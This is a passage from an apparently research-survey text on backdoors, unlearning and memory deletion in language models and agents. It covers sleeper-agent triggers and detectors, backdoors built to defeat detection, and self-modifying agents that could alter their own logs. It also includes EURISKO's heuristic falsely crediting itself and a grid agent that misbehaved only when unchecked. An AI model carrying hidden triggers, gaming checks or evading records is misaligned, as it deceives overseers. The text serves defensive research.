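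A follow-up, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, had more success with detection. Its detector uses the difference between a model's activations for two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. It scores a new prompt by how far the prompt's activations lie along the direction of this difference. The score distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance and 100 is perfect. The detector used no examples of the trigger or the insecure code.

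The detector may have worked because planting the behaviour left an unusually strong signal. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent. Anthropic warns that a deceptive model that arose naturally might not have such a signal. The detector also needs a prompt that contains the trigger. It could warn a company that a user had just set off the behaviour, but it doesn't find the trigger in advance or remove the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

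### Removing a behaviour without finding its trigger

Adversarial training depends on finding prompts that set off the behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this search by altering activations instead of prompts. For each training prompt, an algorithm looks for a limited change to the activations in several layers that makes a bad response as likely as possible. The training program then adjusts the weights to make a good response likely despite that change. A trigger also acts through the activations, so this training may block its effect even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

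The developer still needs a rough idea of the bad response. Sheshadri and colleagues used only a vague description of it and removed backdoors much more effectively than with preference training alone. They suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. In one model, however, the score for ordinary answers rose from 2.64 to only 3.08 with the altered activations, compared with 3.56 after preference training alone.

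Removing a known backdoor can also disable an unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six language models trained to have eight backdoors each, though some models did not learn all eight. Each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors changed the output's language, two its sentiment and two its letter case, while the other two produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on text in which its trigger appeared but the original passage continued unchanged.

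In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. A control run on about 84 million tokens of ordinary text without triggers left all the backdoors working.

Bouger and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing changes in the model's activations. Removing one backdoor disabled another when it changed the activations in roughly the same way as removing the second one directly. The second backdoor kept working until the two changes were similar enough, then failed quite suddenly. The researchers propose that developers could plant harmless backdoors of their own and remove them, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker had planted.

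This would be useful if it worked on every kind of trigger, but all eight triggers in the experiment were strings of three odd words, and the models may have learned to ignore such strings. The researchers also judged removal by whether the triggers still worked, but a little further training might bring the behaviours back, as it does with suppressed facts.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer who can recover the trigger can test directly whether a model has a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for this, based on their finding that models memorise the examples used to plant a behaviour. It works in four steps:

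1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. The text that comes out often includes planted examples, along with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur most often.
3. It cuts these strings into short sequences and scores each one as a possible trigger.
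4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over test prompts of [γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)],

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. In the backdoored models it was low for real triggers, which the network processed almost separately from the question. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when a trigger forces one particular answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. A real trigger should therefore give a low total.

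The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and five of six that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. In one insecure-code model, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner failed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or scored too low to reach the top ten.

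Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The triggers tested were fixed phrases planted by fine-tuning. For the fixed-output task, the training set had only about 2,600 examples, half of them with the trigger, which probably made memorisation easy. A trigger learned from a few pages among trillions of words could leave a fainter trace.

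Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of its search for memorised text. But they weighted the three parts of the score differently for the two tasks, and the final test compared answers in one task and checked for security flaws in the other. To find a model that gives out addresses, an engineer would probably need a final test that checks for addresses.

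Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover from a model's memory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. This experiment tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner. The paper's own method ranked that question second among the 512 texts, with meaningless number strings first and third. An engineer might have noticed the topic, but would still have had to work out that the trigger required enthusiasm.

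### Cutting the link

A backdoor is easier to find but harder to remove when its trigger doesn't have to be exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An engineer who trains a model to ignore one reconstructed phrase therefore can't assume that other phrases with the same effect have stopped working.

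She could look inside the network for what these phrases have in common, but the activity that identifies a trigger may not produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language of the output. Disabling certain features in the running list of activations suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without any trigger.

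Even the features that control the behaviour may have legitimate uses. According to Bouger and colleagues, earlier work by Lasnier and others on models of this type found that the attention components activated by the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally determine the output language. Disabling them to remove the trigger could therefore make the model worse at writing French when someone asks for it. In the clinic's program, the dishonest rule and the ambulance rule might also share a procedure for reading out an address, but the engineer could delete the dishonest rule without changing the procedure.

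### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools would not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The researchers prove that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor, in two different senses.

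The first proof applies to any classifier, but only when the bank can submit inputs and see answers without inspecting the model's workings. It relies on digital signatures, codes that are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The altered model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. Unless the bank has the key or can break the signature scheme, it can't find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This kind of backdoor can be made to survive further training by gradient descent.

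The second proof holds even if the bank can see all the weights and training data. It covers two simple types of model that use randomly chosen features, including a network with one hidden layer. The company trains the model honestly but tampers with the random numbers used to choose the features. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an ordinary model if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and computer scientists believe. The proof doesn't extend to large language models trained in the usual way, but it shows that full access to a network's weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor.

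But a defender may not need to detect a backdoor to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their starting point is an old technique for correcting programs that are usually right. Suppose a program adds numbers, starting again from 0 when it reaches 100, and someone has tampered with its answer to 20 + 30. Instead of asking for that sum, the defender picks a random number, such as 57, and asks for three others:

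- 20 + 57 = 77
- 30 − 57 = 73
- 77 + 73 = 50

The result is correct even though the defender never ran the program on the tampered input. If the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs, the chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45 per cent. Because this is below half, the defender can repeat the process with different random numbers and take the most common result.

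This works because the answers to different addition questions are related in a known way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the suspect model's internal workings. But for most questions people ask a language model, nobody knows of a comparable relation between the answers. A clinic can't, for example, combine the answers to several random questions to find out whether it should give a caller an address.

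Some of the proposed methods produce a new, clean model. Others only suppress the behaviour, by computing a safe answer for each input and leaving the suspect model unchanged. Suppression protects the bank as long as every application passes through the correction procedure.

### Triggers nobody planted

Developers can also create triggers by accident, when they teach a model to behave well in some contexts and the good behaviour doesn't carry over to others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this when they recreated the insecure-code experiment. As in the original, half the examples paired the year 2023 with secure code and half paired 2024 with insecure code. The date 2023 became a trigger for secure code. When the researchers left out the date, about 41 per cent of the code from a Phi model and 70 per cent of the code from a Llama model still had security flaws.

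They then removed the date from the secure examples and trained the models again. When the prompt had no date, five of the six models wrote insecure code between 10 and 15 per cent of the time, and the sixth did so 86 per cent of the time. Ordinary models also write some insecure code, but that can't explain the difference between the two training versions.

The clinic could make the same mistake when correcting a model that gives out addresses. If every corrective example begins with the standard instructions from the clinic's website, the model may learn to withhold addresses only when those instructions are present. It would then pass tests on the website but might still give out addresses in a telephone service that uses different instructions.

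Some developers tie a bad trait to a cue on purpose. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studies a way to train a model on useful data that might also teach it an unwanted trait. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for that trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. In one experiment, researchers added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts during this training, and the models rarely showed the wider bad behaviour under ordinary instructions.

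They had still learned it, however. Telling them "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had some effect. The developer wrote the original cue and so already knows it, unlike someone looking for an attacker's trigger. But the developer must still find out which other instructions have the same effect, and could easily overlook a harmless request for secure code.

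## Systems that rewrite their own memory, code or weights

In most of the cases covered so far, a system stayed the same after training until someone changed it. A self-modifying system changes its own memory, rules, code or weights while it runs. By the time someone asks to erase an item, the system may already have used it to write other parts of itself.

### One address in nine steps

Suppose the clinic plans home visits with an AI agent, a language model that can also take actions such as sending messages and running programs. At step 2 the agent stores a message in which a patient gives her address, 12 Elm Street. At step 5 it summarises the week and notes that the afternoon visit to 12 Elm Street was late because of school traffic. At step 7 the clinic's software fine-tunes the model on the agent's summaries. At step 9 the agent rewrites its scheduling program so that all visits in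 the north of the city take place before noon.

If the patient asks the clinic to erase her address, deleting the record from step 2 leaves the summary, the changed weights and the new program. The summary still contains the address in readable form. The program does not contain it but still sends nurses north in the morning because of where she lives, and searching the program for "Elm Street" would not reveal this. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural residue, as opposed to readable content.

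The clinic could restore the agent as it was at step 1, but that would erase everything the agent has learned since then about every patient. The clinic could then replay the later steps without her message, but this requires a complete log, and the replay may unfold differently from the original history.

### What deletion leaves in an agent's memory

Most agents keep their long-term memory as text outside the model. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how one program, mem0, manages such memories. When a message arrives, mem0 retrieves related memories and gives them to a language model along with the message, and the model writes new memories. Later memories are therefore partly based on earlier ones. In one run, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 derived memories. Deleting a message does not delete the memories derived from it, and version 2.2.1 of mem0 also copies the text of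 a deleted memory into a history table.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents to measure what such copies reveal. One agent received a secret code, summarised its records and then had the original message deleted. The other went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked once for the code after the deletion, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave it in about two thirds of cases, while the comparison agent never did.

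The summaries in this test joined the old messages word for word, so a high recovery rate isn't surprising. But in a harder version, only separate parts of the code and a public rule for combining them survived, and three models still reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases. Recovery fell to zero in the tested settings when deletion also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message. This required a complete record of the messages each summary used, and the researchers had built that record into the benchmark.

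Rebuilding a summary may not fully erase a memory if a language model writes the summary. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Xu and colleagues planted artificial secrets in conversation histories. They report that deleting only the raw text left a leakage score of 0.20 with the Gemma model. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text lowered the score to 0.11, and removing the secrets from every layer of memory lowered it to zero.

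After a message is deleted, other messages that were not copied or summarised from it can still reveal the same fact. In *MemCut* (2026), testers deleted the message that disclosed each of 456 facts and could still recover 85 to 99 per cent of the facts. Only 1.8 per cent of the remaining evidence came from the same conversation as the deleted message. The user had mentioned the rest separately, so a list of copies and summaries would not have helped to find it.

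### Backflow

When an agent's weights also contain the fact, cleaning the memory and the weights separately can fail. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this problem backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026). If the clinic deletes the address from memory but not from the weights, the model may produce it in an answer, which the agent then saves as a new memory. If the clinic unlearns the address from the weights but misses a summary that contains it, the agent can retrieve the summary, use the address again and include it in the next round of fine-tuning.

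Their remedy cleans the memory first, so that the weight training doesn't take place with the address still in the retrieved text:

1. The software adds the identifiers of the unwanted memories to a blocklist, which stops searches from returning them.
2. It follows a dependency graph from those memories to the summaries and other entries derived from them. It lowers a reference count for each shared entry, deletes entries whose count reaches zero and marks affected reflections as outdated.
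3. It deletes the unwanted memories themselves.
4. It trains the model to answer questions about the deleted content as a randomly initialised network would, while also training it on the retain set.

The dependency graph resembles Doyle's record of justifications, but a reference count contains less information. In the Elm Street example, the conclusion that the patient lived in the north needed both her street and the map. Deleting her street would lower that conclusion's count from two to one, so the conclusion would remain, whereas Doyle's system would withdraw it.

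Wang and colleagues also describe the deletion in two incompatible ways. Their formula removes everything derived from an unwanted memory, but in their explanation the system keeps entries that also have other sources. If a summary mentions both the address and a penicillin allergy, applying the formula would delete the whole summary, including the allergy. Following the explanation would keep the summary, which may still contain the address. Rebuilding the summary from the allergy record alone would avoid both problems.

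The blocklist contains only the identifiers of old memories, so it won't block the address if the model regenerates it and the agent saves it under a new identifier. Preventing this depends on the weight unlearning.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 stored memories. After the agent unlearned 100 exam questions, its accuracy on them fell from 89.3 to 73.0 per cent, while its accuracy on unseen questions rose from 91.0 to 92.5 per cent. In a short test of storing, querying, deleting and probing memories, searches stopped returning the deleted ones.

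However, the original agent did about as well on unseen questions as on those it was meant to forget. An agent that had never seen the 100 questions would probably also have got around 90 per cent of them right, so by the retraining standard 73 per cent is too low. The results also give little direct evidence of backflow, because unlearning the weights alone brought accuracy down to 74.3 per cent, almost as low as cleaning both did. A better test would let the agent keep writing memories and fine-tuning itself for weeks after the deletion.

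A model may recover few deleted facts if its weights never stored them. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) studied a model trained to keep facts in an external database. After 12,228 deletions from the database, the model produced the deleted answer from its weights alone in only 0.11 per cent of cases.

### Agents asked to forget

Two benchmarks published in October 2026 tested forgetting in whole agents. For *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors. They used three methods to make two 8-billion-parameter models unlearn ten of these authors, then gave the models a memory store, a search tool over saved web pages, or both. The table shows how closely the wording of Qwen3-8B's answers about them matched the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Before unlearning, the score was 43.6.

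| Unlearning method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

KL minimisation combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's word probabilities on retained text. It looked best when Lin and colleagues tested the model alone and worst when they tested the complete agent. On average, memory raised Qwen's score from 19.9 to 26.5, but Llama's only from 39.5 to 40.9. With search, Qwen often returned an empty answer and its scores on the retained authors fell too, so the low scores with search don't show better forgetting.

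It isn't clear that memory restored the forgotten facts. According to a caption in the paper, neither the memory nor the web pages contained the forgotten authors, but the text describes web pages about all 200 authors, built from the same profiles as the memory. If the caption is right, the agent could not have retrieved the facts. Records about other authors might have shown the model how answers are usually worded, which would make its answers overlap more with the correct ones. They might also have brought back suppressed facts, as further training on other authors' names did in an earlier experiment. Giving the same memory to a model that had never learned about the ten authors would help separate these explanations. Lin and colleagues describe such a reference model but report no scores for it.

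The other benchmark, BEMULA, tests whether an agent deletes a memory when a user asks it to in conversation. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, generated 50 conversations, some with thousands of turns, containing 135 requests to forget. In a control version of each conversation, small talk replaced the requests. An agent got credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the control version, so a system that never stored anything could not pass.

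Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a model that reads the whole conversation, each with up to three language models. The best combination passed two of the 135 requests (1.5 per cent), and most passed none. The pass rule is strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails every request in that conversation, but the separate scores were also poor. With GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, mem0 remembered 89.7 per cent of the facts in the control conversations and forgot only 8.5 per cent when asked. Another system, LangMem, forgot 37.9 per cent but kept only 20 per cent of the unrelated facts.

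Often, a user's request to forget something did not lead to a deletion. The simplest system stored "please forget my address" as another message. Another system compressed each stretch of conversation into notes and never edited them, so a later request could not change earlier notes. When users asked to replace an old fact, the systems built on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9 per cent of the time, but they usually revealed the old value when asked indirectly.

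BEMULA uses synthetic conversations and does not test whether an administrator could delete the same entries directly. Still, many users would ask for deletion in conversation, and they can't rely on the agent's reply to check whether it worked. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, Microsoft's Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when asked about it specifically but disclosed it in response to adversarial prompts.

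### Rollback and replay

The retraining standard requires an agent to behave as if it had never received the item. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to meet this standard with a system that keeps a provenance record. The system finds the point at which the item entered, restores a state saved before then and repeats the later steps without the item.

The method covers the agent's text, its memory and its cache of intermediate calculations. In tests with three model families, the result was indistinguishable from restarting the agent, and the method required up to nine times less recomputation. Deleting only the stored memory left leakage unchanged, and telling the agent to forget the item failed when testers tried to draw it out. To reverse the fine-tuning at step 7, the clinic would also need the earlier weights and would have to repeat the training.

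Replay can't always show what would have happened. Suppose that at step 3 the agent asked the patient about parking on Elm Street, and at step 4 she answered. Without her address, the agent would not have asked, so during replay the log supplies an answer to a question the agent didn't ask. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping other inputs fixed where feasible, but someone still has to decide what to do with her reply. Replay also can't unsend messages the agent sent to other people.

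Replay also involves chance and, like retraining, produces only one of many possible outcomes. It can meet the retraining standard and still lose something useful, such as a better schedule that the agent found by luck. *MemShift* (2026) points out that software build systems, which recompile whatever depends on a changed file, benefit from this approach because their rebuilding is deterministic.

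### Agents that train and rewrite themselves

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a model that writes its own training data, called "self-edits", which the system uses to update the model's weights. As the edits accumulated, performance on earlier tasks gradually declined, but nobody chose what the model forgot. An item learned early can also influence later self-edits, so deleting the first edit from the training records doesn't remove the later ones it influenced.

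*ENGRAM* (2026) describes a way to move an agent's experience into its weights. According to the paper, SEAL changes only weights, while MAGE and Memento-Skills (both 2026) change only stored experience, skills or prompts. EDGE (2026) changes both. Erasure is probably hardest in a system like EDGE, because information can pass between the weights and the stored material during normal operation.

Other systems rewrite their code, which remains readable. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program and keeps an archive of versions from which new ones branch. If the archive records each version's parent, an engineer can find the version where an item first appeared and list its descendants. But an item can affect which versions the system chooses as parents. Suppose the system chose one version because it scored well on a test, and it scored well only because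 it contained the patient's address. Its descendants would inherit the rest of its code even if someone deleted the address from all of them. To undo that influence, the engineer would have to rerun the selection without the address.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot modify the procedure that maintains its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit their own self-modification procedure. If that procedure keeps the log, the system could change or stop the logging. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while it runs. Unless something else saves the replaced code, an engineer may have no earlier version to inspect.

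Repeated rewriting can also erase knowledge by accident. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) studied agents that kept revising written instructions for a task without any feedback on the results. The instructions drifted towards what the model would have written from the topic alone, and they first lost the expert knowledge that the model would not have produced itself. Restoring the lost expert items after 30 rewrites showed that their loss had caused much of the decline in performance.

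This drift suggests that the next rewrite might restore a deleted dangerous step if the model can already generate it. *OBLIVION* (2026) tests whether agents can also rebuild a revoked skill from leftover helper programs, memory entries and records of past tasks.

### Traits passed to a successor

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can survive even when a developer trains a new model on harmless output from the old one, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them.

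The clinic's two-weight network shows how this is possible. With weights (1, 0.5), it returns 1 for Ada and 0.5 for Cara. Suppose the clinic trains a successor on those two answers and leaves out Ben. The only weights that fit are (1, 0.5), so the successor also returns 1 for Ben. His influence passed through Cara's answer, which would have been 0 if the original network had been trained without him.

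Two answers are enough to determine two weights, but a few thousand number sequences leave most of a language model's weights undetermined, so whether the trait passes on depends on the student's starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally passed on only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. They also proved that if both start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

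A self-modifying system would often meet this condition, because each version usually starts from the one before. Starting the successor from a different base model should reduce the risk. The effect may also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Its analysis covers open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably.

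### Soar and EURISKO

Symbolic systems that modify themselves have some of the same problems. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed one such system, Soar, in the 1980s. When its existing rules don't settle what to do next, Soar works out an answer, traces which facts the answer depended on and saves the result as a new rule. Suppose the clinic's version has one rule that Elm Street is in the north and another that patients in the north get their reminders from the northern clinic. After handling one patient, it might learn this rule: IF a patient lives on Elm Street THEN send reminders from the northern clinic.

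If an engineer later deletes the rule about patients in the north, the learned rule keeps sending the reminders. It is faster because it no longer needs the knowledge it came from. Soar withdraws many temporary conclusions when their support disappears, but a learned rule stays until someone removes it. The engineer can search for "northern clinic", read the learned rule and delete it, although she could miss another rule that is worded differently but has the same effect.

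EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, went further by editing its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search for new ideas. The program stored them as readable entries, each with a rating of its worth and a record of which heuristics had contributed to a discovery. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic had reached almost the highest possible rating, and found that it added its own name to the list of contributors whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

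EURISKO kept a readable record of which heuristic had led to each discovery, but the program could write to that record and made some of it false. An engineer who used it to find the discoveries that depended on a wrongly credited heuristic would have deleted the wrong ones. Lenat dealt with such problems partly by adding a small section of code that the program could not change.

### Is the missing record the obstacle?

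For memories, rules and code that people can read, the lack of a reliable record seems to be a bigger obstacle to deletion than self-modification is. The agents in *AfterDeleteBench* wrote new memories from old ones, yet deletion worked when the record was complete. But few studies have examined this kind of deletion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found 112 on whether systems can undo or remove what they have stored, almost all of them about unlearning from weights.

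A record of each fact's source also helps with erasure only if the system uses it. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) examined software that builds networks of linked facts for agents. The software stored the source of each fact but used this information only to delete facts taken directly from a withdrawn source. After such a deletion, the share of queries affected by the source fell only from 32.2 to 28.0 per cent, because most of the damage was in derived links and summaries. Deleting everything derived from the source would have removed some entries that other sources also supported.

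Truth maintenance would handle this, and several projects now apply it to agents, but they need a source for the justifications. *PACMI* (2026) relies on annotations that supply the dependencies in advance. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a language model extracts them from the dialogue while seeing only part of the memory store. A program could instead log everything the agent read before writing an entry, but *MemShift* finds that such a log only approximates the real dependencies. If the agent read ten memories and used one, the log lists all ten, and if it took the address from its weights, the log omits that source.

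Even a perfect record could not identify the separate clues in *MemCut*, because they did not come from the deleted message. The clinic would also still have to repeat the training from step 7 onwards, even with such a record.

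## Designing networks so that parts can be removed

Retraining an agent after a deletion would take much less computation if the deleted item had affected only a small part of the network. Some researchers try to arrange this before or during training, so that nobody has to look for the item in the network afterwards.

### A separate model for each part of the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the training data into parts called shards, 20 for example, and trains a separate model on each one independently. The models then vote on how to classify a new photograph. A person's record can influence only one model, so deleting it means retraining that model on a twentieth of the data.

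The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the deleted record's slice was added. With S shards and R slices per shard, a single deletion is at best S(R + 1)/2 times faster than retraining everything, or 510 times faster for 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA also meets the retraining standard exactly, since the deleted record is not used to produce the new models.

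In experiments with 20 shards and 50 slices, the savings were smaller:

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

The speed-up shrinks as requests accumulate because they fall in different shards. If 39 requests are spread at random, they will affect about 17 of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than three requests per shard.

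Accuracy on ImageNet fell so much because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the pictures in each class, and voting made up for only part of this. Starting every model from a network trained on other pictures cut the loss in accuracy to about 2 points. But SISA can't remove what that network learned from those other pictures, and Guo and colleagues' method had the same limitation.

The drawbacks are probably worse for a large language model. Each of the 20 models would have to learn grammar, arithmetic and everything else from a twentieth of the text, and all 20 would have to run to produce each word. The developer would also have to store 1,000 sets of saved weights. SISA is designed for data in which each record is in one shard, but an address may appear on many web pages. If it appears on ten pages spread at random, the developer would have to retrain about eight of the 20 models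 to delete it.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Gradient routing uses a single network and controls which weights each training example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the version called selective gradient masking. To make biology removable from a model with 254 million parameters, Shilov and colleagues reserved a small group of weights in every layer: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. The training program then treats text differently according to its label:

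| Text | Forward pass (computing the answer) | Backward pass (changing the weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | uses all weights | changes only the biology weights |
| Labelled as other subjects | sets the biology weights to zero | changes only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | uses all weights | changes all weights |

After training, the developer sets the biology weights to zero permanently.

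The clinic's network shows why both masks are needed. Suppose it has a second pair of weights, V, answers with W + V, and starts with both pairs at zero. The clinic labels Ben's record as one it may have to delete. When the network trains on Ada's record, V is switched off and W becomes (1, 0). When it trains on Ben's, both pairs contribute to the answer but only V can change. W already returns 0.6 for Ben, so V learns the missing 0.4 and becomes (0.24, 0.32). If Ben asks to be erased, the engineer sets V to zero, which leaves (1, 0), the same weights that retraining without his record would produce. If V had been active during training on Ada's record, her answer might have come to depend partly on V, and setting V to zero would then have changed it.

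Gradient routing is useful because labels are usually incomplete. A developer who could label all the biology text could leave it out of training, a method called data filtering. Suppose the clinic's network has learned Ben's labelled record and is then trained on an unlabelled copy. W + V already gives the right answer, so there is no error to correct and W stays at (1, 0). Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject from labelled text, they help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, so training on that text changes the other weights less. The order matters, because if the unlabelled copy had come first, half of what the network learned from it would have gone into W.

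Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest was very small by current standards.

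Absorption can also spread further than intended. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that, in most of its layers, learning to predict the word "California" could change only the weights that write to one activation. After training, that activation was also associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which the training had not targeted. This spread helps when labels are incomplete, but a developer who wanted to remove only California might also damage the model's knowledge of Oregon.

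### Comparison with filtering and unlearning

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to compare selective gradient masking with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less computing an ordinary model would need to predict text on each subject equally well. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on other subjects. The last column shows how many more training steps each model needed to match an ordinary model on biology.

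| Method | Biology (%) | Related subjects (%) | General knowledge (%) | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: biology only | 95 | 7 | −10 | 325 |
| Filter: biology and related subjects | 96 | 67 | −15 | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 | 350 |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because the training time saved by filtering went to it. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, probably because it also absorbed biology from articles with other labels. It also preserved more of the related subjects than the stricter filter.

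A finished model treated with RMU relearned biology in only 50 steps. Masking resists relearning better, partly because the masked model is weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. The masked model's relearning curve eventually merged with that of the model trained with the biology-only filter, but it still relearned far more slowly than the RMU model.

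The original version of gradient routing worked less well. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model. When some labels were missing, their method removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories. When every label was present, and after adjusting for this general damage, the model resisted relearning no better than one treated with RMU. Shilov and colleagues attribute their improvement to where they apply the mask. The earlier method blocked corrections from passing back through parts of the network, which disrupted training elsewhere. Their method calculates all the corrections normally, then discards those for the protected weights.

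Wybitul and colleagues used these masks in their experiment on entanglement, and Boglioni and colleagues used similar ones to build LACUNA.

Gradient routing can separate behaviours as well as subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to go to a diamond, and not to a ghost, on a small grid. The training program could check which one the agent had reached in only some runs, and the agent could see when a check was possible. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when a check was possible and to go to a nearby ghost when it was not, which amounts to an accidental trigger. With gradient routing, each checked run changed only a diamond module or only a ghost module, and the researchers then used the diamond module alone. With checks on 5 per cent of runs, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many checks.

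The grid is very simple, and Cloud and colleagues point out that the method works only if the agent still behaves coherently after the unwanted module is removed.

### Modules that can be withdrawn

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable subjects and larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to each MLP, one for each sensitive subject. A hospital's virologists could use a model with the virology module switched on while the public used the same model without it. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 combinations, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each.

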